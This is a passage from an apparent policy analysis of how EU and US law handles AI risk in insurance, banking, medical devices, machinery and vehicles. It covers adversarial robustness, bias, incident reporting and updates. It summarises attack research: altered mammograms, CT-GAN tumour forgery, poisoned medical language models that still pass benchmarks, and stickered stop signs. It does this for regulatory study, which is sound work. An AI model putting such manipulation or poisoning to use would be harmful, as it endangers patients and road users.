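An insurer faces the same questions when it prices life or health cover. Most other insurance AI, including models that price motor or home cover, is subject to existing insurance law but not to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority explained what that law requires in its *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025). The opinion leaves out high-risk AI to avoid overlapping rules, so it does not settle how much of an insurer's existing evidence counts under the AI Act for a life insurance model.

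EIOPA found a basis in insurance law for each of a set of topics much like those in the Act's requirements, though some of the connections are weak. For fairness, it relies on the duty to act honestly and in customers' best interests. For training data, it relies partly on a rule that the data behind an insurer's reserves must be complete, accurate and appropriate. That rule is meant to ensure that the insurer can pay claims, but EIOPA applies the same three criteria to the data used to train a pricing model. It maintains that it is interpreting the law without adding requirements.

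The resulting standard is softer than the AI Act's. Insurers should make "reasonable efforts" to remove bias, in proportion to the possible impact. EIOPA is more specific about explanations. Supervisors and auditors should be able to get a comprehensive account of how the system works, and customers should get, on request, a simple account of how it influenced a decision that materially affects them. Banks could use the same two levels of explanation for their credit models.

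An annex with examples from a stakeholder group shows why fairness is hard to test in insurance. Demographic parity requires a model to give each group a favourable outcome at the same rate, while actuarial fairness requires customers with the same risk to pay the same price. If young drivers have more accidents, an insurer that offers its lowest price to equal shares of young and older drivers meets demographic parity, but it charges some drivers less than others with the same risk. EIOPA leaves the choice of measure to the insurer, so two insurers could both report that their models are fair while using different measures.

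The Actuarial Association of Europe (AAE, 2025) pointed out a weakness in the boundary, noting that AI in motor or home insurance might affect access to essential services and that a claims decision could have life-altering financial consequences. A family whose insurer wrongly rejects its claim after a house fire could lose more than one that pays too much for life cover, yet only the life insurance model is high-risk. EIOPA's final opinion (2025) partly addresses this by telling insurers to consider whether the cover is compulsory or important for financial inclusion. However, the opinion is addressed to national supervisors, so its effect depends on them. EIOPA plans to review their practice in August 2027, two years after publication.

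### The American approach

US bank supervisors rely on the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three agencies issued jointly on 17 April to replace guidance from 2011. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" from using models, such as losses or errors in financial statements. Under this definition, wrongly refusing the recent arrivals counts as model risk only if it costs the bank money.

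Within that limit, the guidance calls for much the same work as the ECB's guide. Banks check whether a model's design and assumptions make sense, compare its predictions with what happened, and keep monitoring it. Experts independent enough to object and senior enough to get changes made should challenge the model throughout its life. Their reports could support the accuracy part of an AI Act file just as the European validation could, with the same gaps.

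The guidance has much less legal force than the AI Act. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It accepts that a bank may sometimes need to use a model before validating it, for example to meet an urgent business need. The AI Act has no such exception for high-risk systems, which providers must test before putting them into service.

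OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, also rescinds the agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still protects US applicants by forbidding discrimination in lending and requiring lenders to give reasons for refusals. As in the EU, though, a bank's model-risk file may not contain the evidence the bank needs to show that it complies with that law.

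The new guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks with some independence, as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers other AI models, such as the credit model in the example. Banks should use their own risk management to set controls for the excluded systems. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticised the agencies for leaving this to bankers. The agencies said they would ask for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but on 9 July *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consulting firm CRA, still described the request as planned.

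The AI Act has no exclusion of this kind. If a bank used a language model to read applicants' account statements and rate their creditworthiness, the EU would treat the system as high-risk from December 2027 and require tests, logs and human oversight. In the United States, the guidance that covers a far simpler scoring formula would not cover this system.

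## Adversarial robustness: which rules require a test against deliberate manipulation

Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs to cause errors. The hospital study of the scan reader, the warehouse robot's trials and the bank's validation did not measure it, because none of them used inputs altered in this way.

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

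Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every alteration in a stated set. For scans, the set might contain all changes that keep each pixel within 1 per cent of its original brightness. A scan fails if any of those changes causes an error.

Let *f* be the model, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and *S*(*x*) the set of versions of *x* that the test allows. Then:

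- Clean accuracy is the share of inputs for which *f*(*x*) = *y*.
- Robust accuracy is the share of inputs for which *f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*).

The set of allowed alterations normally includes leaving the input unchanged, so an input the model already gets wrong counts as an error in both clean and robust accuracy. Robust accuracy therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, and an ordinary test, which measures clean accuracy, gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

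In a hypothetical case, the maker of the scan reader requires 90 per cent accuracy and tests the model on 1,000 scans. The model classifies 940 correctly, so its clean accuracy of 94 per cent meets the requirement. Testers then search for small alterations that change the model's answer. They find none for 610 of the correctly classified scans, so its robust accuracy is 61 per cent, which is below the requirement. An ordinary test report would count the 330 scans that the testers altered successfully as correct.

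Even the 61 per cent may be too high, because better testers might have found alterations that these missed. A mathematical proof that no alteration in the set changes the answer would give a lower bound on robust accuracy, but such proofs usually work only for very small alterations. A figure for robust accuracy means little unless the manufacturer states which alterations it allowed and how hard the testers searched.

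Machine-learning researchers often compare the two figures and treat a smaller gap as better robustness, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025). The gap alone can be misleading. A model with 62 per cent clean accuracy and 60 per cent robust accuracy has a gap of two points, compared with 33 for the scan reader, yet it misreads more of both the altered and the unaltered scans.

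Tests with poor images or unfamiliar scanners measure resistance to unintended changes, which *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) calls natural robustness. They do not measure resistance to deliberate manipulation. Suppose one in every 1,000 possible alterations of a scan fools the model. A tester who tries ten random alterations per scan will find a failure on about 1 per cent of scans (1 − 0.999¹⁰). An attacker who keeps searching can find one on every scan, so the robust accuracy is zero.

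### What happens to medical AI under attack

Measured drops in accuracy can be larger than in the invented case. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety under attacks of adversarial images*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) altered the parts of mammograms that matter for diagnosis. The AI model then misdiagnosed 69.1 per cent of the cases it had got right before. At that rate, the scan reader's 940 correct answers would fall to about 290. Five radiologists trying to spot the altered images found between 29 and 71 per cent of them, so human oversight would help, but not reliably.

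Some alterations also mislead people. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues added lung cancers to CT scans or removed them, and showed the scans to three radiologists. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99 per cent of the patients with an added tumour and judged 94 per cent of those with a removed tumour to be healthy. Even after learning about the tampering, they misdiagnosed 60 per cent of the first group and 87 per cent of the second. A more robust model would help little against forgeries this good, because a scan with the tumour removed does show a healthy lung. The hospital has to stop people from changing the file, or at least detect changes, for example with digital signatures.

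Attackers can also tamper with a model's training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001 per cent of the training text with medical misinformation. The poisoned models repeated medical errors more often than clean models, but scored as well on the usual medical benchmarks. A poisoned model could therefore pass all of a manufacturer's ordinary accuracy tests.

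These research experiments show that accuracy on unmanipulated inputs is a poor guide to performance under attack. They do not give failure rates for products on sale, and two of them are several years old.

### What Article 15 requires

The AI Act treats accidents and attacks in separate paragraphs. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change what a system does or how well it works. It lists poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

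What researchers call adversarial robustness mostly falls under "cybersecurity" in the Act, while the Act's "robustness" concerns unintentional causes, as Nolte and colleagues explain. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) uses "robustness" for a system's ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. The choice of word has legal consequences, because the Act lets some providers meet the cybersecurity requirements through another law, but not the robustness requirements. Nolte and colleagues have the better reading, since paragraph 5 mentions altered inputs in a sentence about AI-specific vulnerabilities, directly after one on cybersecurity.

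Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults (paragraph 4) but only "resilient" against attacks (paragraph 5). The slightly lower standard for attacks may be justified because providers have more control over their own errors than over what attackers do. Only paragraph 4 expressly mentions organisational measures, such as rules on who may handle the data, although such rules are among the cheapest protections against data poisoning.

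Providers must include measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate", and they are the first to judge whether the measures are appropriate. The maker of the scan reader could argue that scans never leave the hospital's network, so nobody can alter them. That argument might be reasonable for one hospital, but not for a service that receives scans from dozens of clinics over the internet. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a self-driving car, for which protection against such attacks is crucial, with an epidemiologist's forecast of the spread of a virus, for which it may not matter.

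The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may also exclude people who manipulate a system they are allowed to use. A radiographer who alters a scan to support a false insurance claim has a valid login. A loan applicant who arranges her true financial details to get the best score is using the bank's form as the bank invited her to. A court might treat the radiographer as unauthorised for that purpose, but it is harder to see how it could treat the applicant that way.

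Article 15 contains no numerical limit and does not mention a test against attack. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity. The duty to test comes from other articles. If the provider's risk analysis under Article 9 identifies altered scans as a risk, the provider must test its protection against them, using limits set in advance. Article 13 requires the instructions to include information about robustness and cybersecurity. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (2024) interprets this as including metrics and their limitations. On that reading, a provider needs to have tried an attack to have a metric to report.

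The AI Act therefore requires a test against manipulation when manipulation is a foreseeable risk, but a provider that overlooks the risk, or argues that it does not apply, can avoid the test. The Act also does not specify whether 61 per cent is good enough. Nolte and colleagues point out that nobody can expect a complex model to resist every attack, so the acceptable level depends on the system's purpose, the state of the art and the remaining risk.

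### Comparing the sectors

All four sectors have security rules outside the AI Act that cover the risk of deliberate manipulation, but a company could comply with them without ever testing its system on an altered input. The verdicts in the table are judgements about what the rules require a company to show.

| Sector | Existing security rules | Altered inputs | Poisoned training data | Tampered pre-trained parts | AI-specific rule |
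|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Secure development and protection against unauthorised access | General rule, no named test | General rule, no named test | General rule, no named test | Article 15(5), from 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery | Resistance to foreseeable malicious attempts; protection of critical software and data | General rule from 20 January 2027, no named test | No clear rule | General rule once the part is in the machine | Delegated acts, due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
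| Vehicles | UN Regulation 155: risk assessment, and tests of the maker's security measures | Test only if the maker has identified the risk | Test only if the maker has identified the risk | General rule on risks from suppliers | None with a date |
| Finance | Regular security tests, and simulated attacks on selected firms | Test of IT systems, with no mention of models | General rule on protecting data | General rule on risks from suppliers | Article 15(5), from 2 December 2027, for high-risk uses |

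Machinery law has the most useful general rule for altered inputs. A warehouse robot's control system has to withstand certain malicious attempts, and a printed pattern that hides a worker from its cameras would be one. The maker could hardly prove compliance without testing a few patterns. Poisoned training data is harder to cover, because the rule on corruption protects the data and software in the machine, and someone may have poisoned the training images a year before the first robot left the factory.

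Regulation 155 requires carmakers to test, before approval, that their own security measures work. If a carmaker's risk assessment omits altered road signs, the carmaker has no measure against them and so nothing to test. The approval authority can object to the omission if a reviewer notices it.

Financial firms face the strictest duty to test. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, they must test their important IT systems regularly, and firms selected by supervisors must also undergo a simulated attack at least every three years. The hired attackers typically try to break into the firm's network. A bank could pass this test without anyone having tried to fool its credit model, because a manipulated loan application arrives through the ordinary customer form and requires no break-in.

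Banks could fix this fairly cheaply by adding the credit model to the list of systems their testers attack. Carmakers face the least legal pressure to do something similar, because no date has been set for AI-specific rules on vehicles.

### The cybersecurity shortcuts

Article 42(2) of the AI Act lets some providers meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements with evidence produced for other purposes. A system with a certificate or statement of conformity from a European cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet those requirements, but Nolte and colleagues note that the presumption applies only to what the certificate covers. A certificate about encryption, for example, would create no presumption that the system can withstand deliberately altered scans.

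Legislators added the other shortcut, Article 42(3), in July 2026. It relies on the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. High-risk AI that falls under both laws counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies three conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act:

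- The product meets the Act's security requirements, for example on access control, data integrity and updates.
- The manufacturer has the required processes for finding and fixing weaknesses, including regular security tests.
- The EU declaration of conformity demonstrates "the level of cybersecurity protection required under Article 15" of the AI Act.

The third condition greatly narrows the shortcut. Manufacturers can use it only if they have already shown the level of protection that Article 15 requires. That level includes resistance to altered inputs where appropriate, so encrypted connections and timely updates alone are not enough.

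Under Article 42(3), systems that fulfil the conditions are deemed to comply, without further qualification. Recital 19 of the Digital Omnibus limits this to requirements "in so far as" the declaration covers them, and adds that the relationship between the two laws should stay as it was. This slight difference hardly matters for altered inputs, because if the declaration does not cover them, the manufacturer either fails the third condition or gets credit only for the other requirements.

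The declaration is the weak point because it contains no test results. It is a short document that identifies the product and manufacturer and lists the relevant standards and certificates, so it can hardly "demonstrate" a level of protection. The evidence has to be in the technical file, and somebody has to check it. For credit-scoring software, the provider normally assesses its own compliance under the AI Act, so no outside body would check whether the declaration is based on even one attack test. Certain security-critical products, such as firewalls, must go through the Cyber Resilience Act's stricter procedure for the security part, even if the provider does its own assessment of the AI.

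Recital 51 of the Cyber Resilience Act helps close this gap. Under it, the manufacturer's security risk assessment for high-risk AI should take account of data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A recital cannot create a duty on its own, but an authority could cite it to argue that an assessment is incomplete if it ignores such attacks.

The Cyber Resilience Act may also discourage testing, because it bars manufacturers from selling a product with "known exploitable vulnerabilities" where the risk assessment makes that requirement applicable. If a company runs an attack test and finds 330 scans or loan applications that fool its model, it knows of a vulnerability that it would not have known about without the test. The definition limits this effect, because a weakness counts as exploitable only if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". Companies would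 still be more willing to test if the Commission stated that a measured and documented robust accuracy below 100 per cent does not by itself prevent a sale.

### Which products can use the new route

The shortcut is unavailable for many products that could injure someone, because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, in vitro diagnostics, vehicles covered by the general safety regulation, certified aviation products and marine equipment. The Commission can also limit how the Act applies to other products whose sectoral rules protect at least as well.

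| Product | Does the Cyber Resilience Act cover it? | Can the provider use Article 42(3)? |
|---|---|---|
| Scan reader | No, because it is a medical device | No |
| Automated shuttle | No, because vehicle safety law covers it | No |
| Warehouse robot with a network connection | Yes | No, because Article 42 does not apply to Section B products |
| Connected gas boiler with high-risk AI | Yes | Yes |
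| Credit model that a bank builds for its own use | No, because the bank does not supply it to anyone | No |
| Credit-scoring program that a company sells to banks | Yes, if it connects to a device or network | Yes |

A bank that develops its own model must therefore show directly that it meets Article 15(5), while a software company selling the same model can rely on its declaration. For the robot, the result depends on whether the Commission copies the shortcut into machinery law when it writes the AI requirements. Copying the third condition too would be better, because otherwise ordinary IT security could replace the attack test for a machine that moves among people.

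The AI Act's requirements for credit scoring apply from 2 December 2027, nine days before most of the Cyber Resilience Act applies on 11 December. During those nine days, the software company must meet the AI Act's requirements but cannot yet rely on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to do so.

Companies have little official help with combining the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The Commission published more than 80 pages of non-binding guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act on 27 July 2026, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Product Compliance Institute's *Draft Commission guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reported that the earlier draft mentioned the AI Act and the financial sector's resilience law only as possible subjects for later guidance.

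When the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, it had already listed guidelines on the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act as in preparation. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission to clarify AI Act interplay with cyber rules*, reported that a group of stakeholders and national authorities would first meet on the subject that November. The guidelines appear not to have been published by early December 2026. They could be most useful by specifying what a declaration must refer to before it counts as covering altered inputs.

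### The altered road sign

Suppose someone puts stickers on a stop sign along the automated shuttle's route. A human driver would still recognise the sign, but the shuttle's camera network reads it as a speed limit. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) showed that this is possible. Its altered stop sign misled the targeted model in every laboratory image and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames filmed from a moving car.

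The shuttle's engineers may find that neither team has taken responsibility for this case. The safety team, working with ISO 21448, studies performance limits such as low sun, snow and worn paint. The security team, working with ISO/SAE 21434, protects the shuttle's computers and connections. Somebody put the stickers there on purpose, but they involve no fault in the shuttle and no access to its computers, so each team can reasonably believe that the other is dealing with them.

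The stickers fit the description in Article 15(5) of the AI Act of an input designed to cause a mistake, but the article does not apply directly to vehicles.

The manufacturer can solve most of the problem by organising its tests around the effect on the shuttle rather than the cause. One test plan could include signs that are clean, dirty, partly hidden by a branch, damaged by vandals and altered to mislead the network. For each group, the engineers would record how often the network misreads the sign and how often the shuttle then fails to stop. A named person would have to be responsible for the whole plan, so that two departments do not each leave the signs altered to mislead the network for the other to test.

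The two measurements can differ greatly because a vehicle sees a sign many times as it approaches. If the network misread 84.8 per cent of frames and the errors were independent, it would read the sign correctly at least once in 20 frames about 96 per cent of the time (1 − 0.848²⁰). The errors are not independent, since the same stickers cause all of them, so the true figure would be lower. The shuttle may also have a map that shows where it must stop, but the map would not include a temporary sign that road workers put up that morning.

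### Are realistic attacks too rare to matter?

Many engineers would object that attacks like this are mainly a laboratory concern. A researcher may know the model in detail and can try thousands of alterations, while a vandal who wants to cause a crash can just steal the stop sign. Criminals who attack hospitals usually want money, and locking the hospital's files is an easier way to get it than hiding tumours in scans. On this view, companies should focus on safeguards around the model, such as maps, laser scanners, access controls and a radiologist who reads every scan.

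Research on whole vehicles partly supports them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) traced the effects of well-known stop-sign attacks through the complete driving system and found that none made the car break a traffic rule. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested published attacks against commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks succeeded every time against a particular function, but overall success rates were much lower than earlier research suggested. A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a sign in memory once they have detected it.

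The same research also shows why a manufacturer can't know how well its safeguards resist attack until someone has attacked them. The 2023 study found that the earlier attacks failed, but its own attack, which took the whole vehicle into account, raised the rate of traffic violations by around 70 per cent. A vehicle's memory for signs could even help an attacker who displays a fake one, because a single convincing frame might be enough.

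Article 15(5) also limits how far a company can rely on safeguards around the model. It refers separately to training data, pre-trained components, inputs and the model, and Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers must assess the components individually before judging the whole system. Even if a laser scanner makes the shuttle safe enough, on their reading the camera network still needs its own robustness figure.

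The objection is stronger when it concerns the cost of protecting the model, because some defences may reduce ordinary accuracy. Nolte and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether this trade-off is unavoidable. Suppose the maker of the scan reader can raise robust accuracy from 61 to 80 per cent, but clean accuracy falls from 94 to 92 per cent. If *q* is the share of scans that someone has altered in the most damaging way, the two versions have these error rates:

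- Original model: 0.06(1 − *q*) + 0.39*q*
- Protected model: 0.08(1 − *q*) + 0.20*q*

The two models make equally many mistakes when *q*, the share of scans that attackers alter, is about 9.5 per cent. Below that, the protected model makes more mistakes, and patients would be harmed by a defence against an attack that may never happen. If an error caused by an attacker did 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, perhaps because the attacker chose the victim, the protected model would do less harm overall once attackers altered about one scan in 950, which is still far more often than anyone has reported.

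However, a single *q* is too simple for some products. An attacker who finds one pattern that hides a pedestrian can print it many times, and every shuttle with the same network will make the same mistake. Ordinary errors are usually scattered, so they rarely overwhelm a hospital or a city at once.

The lack of reported attacks is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful alteration leaves no obvious trace. A radiologist who later discovers a missed tumour will probably blame the software or the image. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, starting with a warning within 24 hours, as Jones Day describes. These reports may eventually show how often attackers target AI in connected products, but they will not cover the scan reader or the shuttle, because the Act excludes both.

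The calculation is a good argument against requiring every manufacturer to reach a high robust accuracy, but it does not justify failing to measure it. Measuring it does not change the model or its clean accuracy, and the comparison above requires the 61 per cent figure. The maker of the scan reader could keep the original model, spend its money on signed image files, and record both clean and robust accuracy with the alterations its testers tried. A notified body could then question that decision, and a hospital that receives scans over the internet could decide whether the product suits it. A draft European standard on AI cybersecurity could make such a record routine if it specified how to choose the alterations.

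## Bias, software updates and bought-in models: other risks the rules can miss

Even after a thorough attack test, the maker of the scan reader might not know whether the software works equally well for all patients. An update might also change the software after the test, and the software might include a model that another company trained. Sectoral law covers each of these risks only in part.

### Products that are safe on average

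An average can hide large differences between groups. In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues ran eight pedestrian detectors on street images and found that the miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. These were research models working from single images, and a shuttle with a laser scanner should do better. But its maker cannot know whether the scanner closes the gap unless it measures results for children separately.

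Products that regulators have cleared can have such gaps too. A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger, usually without any AI. *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020) compared the clip's readings with blood samples from US patients. When the clip showed 92 to 96 per cent, the true figure was below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of the measurements from Black patients and 3.6 per cent of those from white patients. US guidance from 2013 recommended that accuracy studies include at least two people with dark skin, or 15 per cent of participants if that was more. It set no separate accuracy limit for them, so a good average across all participants could hide poor accuracy for people with dark skin.

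The AI Act goes further. Under Article 10, providers must look for harmful bias and take measures against it. Article 9 requires them to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and Article 13 requires the instructions to give performance for specific groups "when appropriate". But the Act sets no maximum gap in performance between groups either. The scan reader's maker could find that its software misses twice as many tumours in younger patients, print this in the instructions and argue that a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

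One of the Act's presumptions may also give false reassurance about bias. Under Article 42(1), a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its training and test data reflect the setting where customers will use it. This presumption does not cover the check for bias, so a system trained and tested on scans from the right kind of hospital could qualify even if hardly any of the scans came from younger patients.

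Manufacturers can argue that equal performance across groups is sometimes impossible. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which makes tumours harder for both radiologists and software to see. Older patients would lose a useful product if manufacturers couldn't sell it until the gap closed. This is a good argument against a fixed limit on the gap, but manufacturers still need separate figures for each group to support it, and hospitals need those figures to know when to rely on the software less.

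### When bias rules become health and safety rules

Article 10 of the AI Act covers bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. For machinery, the Commission has to write the Act's duties into sectoral law, but it has the power to add only "health and safety requirements". Such requirements can clearly address bias that causes injuries, but perhaps not bias that only disadvantages people.

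Suppose the warehouse robot always detects wheelchair users but sometimes brakes for one who is nowhere near its path. It stops needlessly in one of every 20 encounters with wheelchair users and one of every 200 with other workers. A wheelchair user who meets robots 100 times a shift would face five needless stops per shift, while a colleague with as many encounters would face one every two shifts. If each stop blocks the aisle and the employer pays by output, the wheelchair user earns less. The stops injure nobody, and a safety engineer might consider the robot cautious.

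The Commission has some grounds for covering this case because it must take into account the AI Act's objectives, which include protecting fundamental rights. But a manufacturer could argue in court that a rule against discrimination is not a health and safety requirement and exceeds the Commission's power.

The Commission could avoid most of that dispute by requiring makers to measure both missed people and needless stops for each relevant group. Needless stops also affect safety, because workers may disable a protective device that annoys them.

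EU employment law forbids discrimination against disabled workers whatever the machinery rules contain, so the wheelchair user would still have a claim against the employer. But the employer did not build the detector and may have no figures on it, and equality bodies would also have trouble getting them. Article 77 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, lets these bodies request AI Act documents from market surveillance authorities. The Digital Omnibus widened the article beyond the uses in Annex III, so it also covers the scan reader. It does not apply to Section B products, so an equality body investigating the robot would need powers under another law.

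### How incident reporting is split

The AI Act normally requires providers to report serious incidents within 15 days of becoming aware of them, or within 10 days if someone has died. But under Article 73(10), the only incidents medical device makers must report to the AI Act authority are breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. They report deaths and injuries under device law.

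Article 73(9) sets a similar limit for Annex III systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the European Commission's September 2025 draft guidance on these rules applies the limit to financial services and critical infrastructure as well as medical devices. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what financial firms would still have to report.

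| Incident | Report under sectoral law | Report under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The scan reader misses a tumour and the patient dies | Yes, to the device authority | No |
| The scan reader works worse for one ethnic group, in breach of EU equality law | Only if patients come to serious harm | Yes |
| A bank's model unlawfully rejects women | Only if it is also a major IT incident | Yes |
| AI in a gas boiler causes a serious fire | Depends on product law | Yes, because neither limit applies |
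| The automated shuttle injures a child | Yes, under vehicle rules | No, because it is a Section B product |

The split saves device makers from reporting a death twice, but it can separate facts that need to be read together. In a hypothetical example, the scan reader checks scans from 1,000 patients with tumours in a year, and hospitals report 30 missed tumours to the manufacturer, nine of them in patients under 40. The device authority sees 30 individual errors, most of them in older patients. But if only 100 of the 1,000 patients are under 40, the miss rate is 9 per cent for them (9 ÷ 100) and 2.3 per cent for everyone else (21 ÷ 900).

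Incident reports alone cannot show whether the software is less accurate for some groups of patients, because they do not include how many patients it got right. The manufacturer has to collect that number for each group through its monitoring after sale. According to the FAQ on the European Commission's website, device makers are expected to have ways of detecting bias that their earlier tests missed, partly through the software's logs. A log that records only the software version and the result would not be enough to do this.

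The AI Act authority might not hear about this case even if the manufacturer found the pattern. EU legislation forbids racial discrimination in health care, but its general ban on age discrimination covers only work. A higher miss rate in younger patients may therefore not breach any EU obligation that protects fundamental rights. The same difference between ethnic groups could breach one, although the manufacturer might try to justify it. Someone who reports a death only has to suspect that the software contributed, whereas someone who reports discrimination comes close to admitting that the product broke the law. The Commission could require a report whenever the gap between groups exceeds a figure in the manufacturer's monitoring plan, whether or not the gap is unlawful.

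### When an update needs a new assessment

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system must go through a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The text that Osborne Clarke reproduces defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose.

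Sectoral laws set different tests for which changes need approval. Under the MDR, a notified body that has approved a device's technical file must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Under UN Regulation 156, an authority first certifies the carmaker's software update process for up to three years. The carmaker then checks before each release whether the update affects anything in the type approval and, if so, applies to extend the approval or get a new one.

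The same change can therefore count under one law and not the other. The verdicts below are judgements, because the Commission had not published its guidelines on substantial modification by June 2026, when the think tank CERRE published *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*.

| Change after sale | New assessment under the AI Act? | Outside check under sectoral law? |
|---|---|---|
| The scan reader stops storing some logs to save space | Probably, because logging is a high-risk requirement | Probably not, if diagnosis stays the same |
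| The maker of an infusion pump with AI dosing changes the tubing | No, because the AI stays the same | Yes, if it could affect safety or performance |
| A bank lowers the risk limit above which it refuses loans | Unclear, because the model stays the same but its errors affect different people | Probably not, if the capital model stays the same |
| The shuttle's maker retrains the camera network | No, because the shuttle is a Section B product | Only if the maker finds that it affects the approval |

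The bank's case resembles a CERRE example in which a personnel department lowers the cut-off for a shortlist using settings the vendor provides. The code and training data stay the same, but different people lose out.

Changes planned in advance may not require reassessment. Article 43(4) expressly exempts only planned changes to systems that keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that freezes its model and retrains it every few months has to rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes any change "foreseen or planned" in the first assessment. According to the FAQ, a planned change to a device that keeps learning does not count as a change to the certified device under the MDR either. But the FAQ is not binding, and the MDR contains no such exemption.

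CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A plan to "retrain every quarter on new data" would cover almost anything. A notified body should accept a plan for the scan reader only if it specifies where new scans may come from, which parts of the model may change, and what results the model must achieve for each group of patients before release. The plan should also include a way to return to the previous version.

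Manufacturers may also avoid improving older products. If the scan reader is exempt from the AI Act's requirements because it was already on sale, retraining it to find more tumours in younger patients could count as a significant design change and trigger all the requirements at once, so the maker might leave the old model alone. The Commission could reduce this problem by explaining that retraining to correct a bias, with the design otherwise unchanged, is not a significant design change.

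### What happens to the old evidence

An update also affects every claim that relied on tests of the old version. Suppose the maker of the scan reader retrains version 2.1 and runs the new version 2.2 on the same 200 patients with tumours:

| Patients | Tumours | Version 2.1 finds | Version 2.2 finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 40 or over | 180 | 168 | 174 |
| All | 200 | 184 (92%) | 186 (93%) |

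Version 2.2 finds more tumours overall, but only 60 per cent of those in younger patients, down from 80 per cent. That drop bears directly on the AI Act's bias requirements. The update still passes the manufacturer's 85 per cent rule, since the lower end of its interval is 88.6 per cent, so a manufacturer that looked only at the total might conclude that the update does not affect safety.

If the four new misses were the only results that changed for younger patients, the decline could be due to chance. Even if both versions were equally good for this group, four changed results would all be better or all be worse one time in eight. The manufacturer would need more scans from younger patients before releasing the update.

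The old scans also become less useful each time the manufacturer tests on them. If engineers train twenty candidate versions and release the one that scores best on these 200 patients, part of its lead will be luck. After a few years of updates, they may have tuned the software to this particular set of scans. The manufacturer can keep the old set to spot sudden changes, but it needs fresh scans to support a claim about accuracy. One fresh set could again provide evidence under both laws.

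### Updates that affect someone else's product

CERRE describes a hospital where four AI systems from different vendors pass results to each other. System A estimates the risk of an operation. System C later monitors patients on the ward and raises the alarm sooner for those System A rated high-risk. The maker of System A then retrains it on data from a larger, more recent group of patients, under a plan that its first assessment covered. The update makes System A more accurate for elderly patients and is probably not a substantial modification.

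Suppose System A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 150. System C will treat the other 50 as low-risk and wait longer before raising the alarm. It may miss some who are getting worse, although nobody has changed its software. System C's maker tested it with the old ratings, so the test evidence no longer describes what happens on the ward.

The AI Act partly covers this. Article 72 requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their systems interact with other AI systems, and the FAQ describes this as the main change for device makers' monitoring. But the two vendors may have no contract with each other, and the maker of System C may not learn of the update until alarms start coming late. The hospital connected the systems, so it arguably controls the data that System C receives. If it does, Article 26(4) requires it to ensure those data suit System C's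 purpose.

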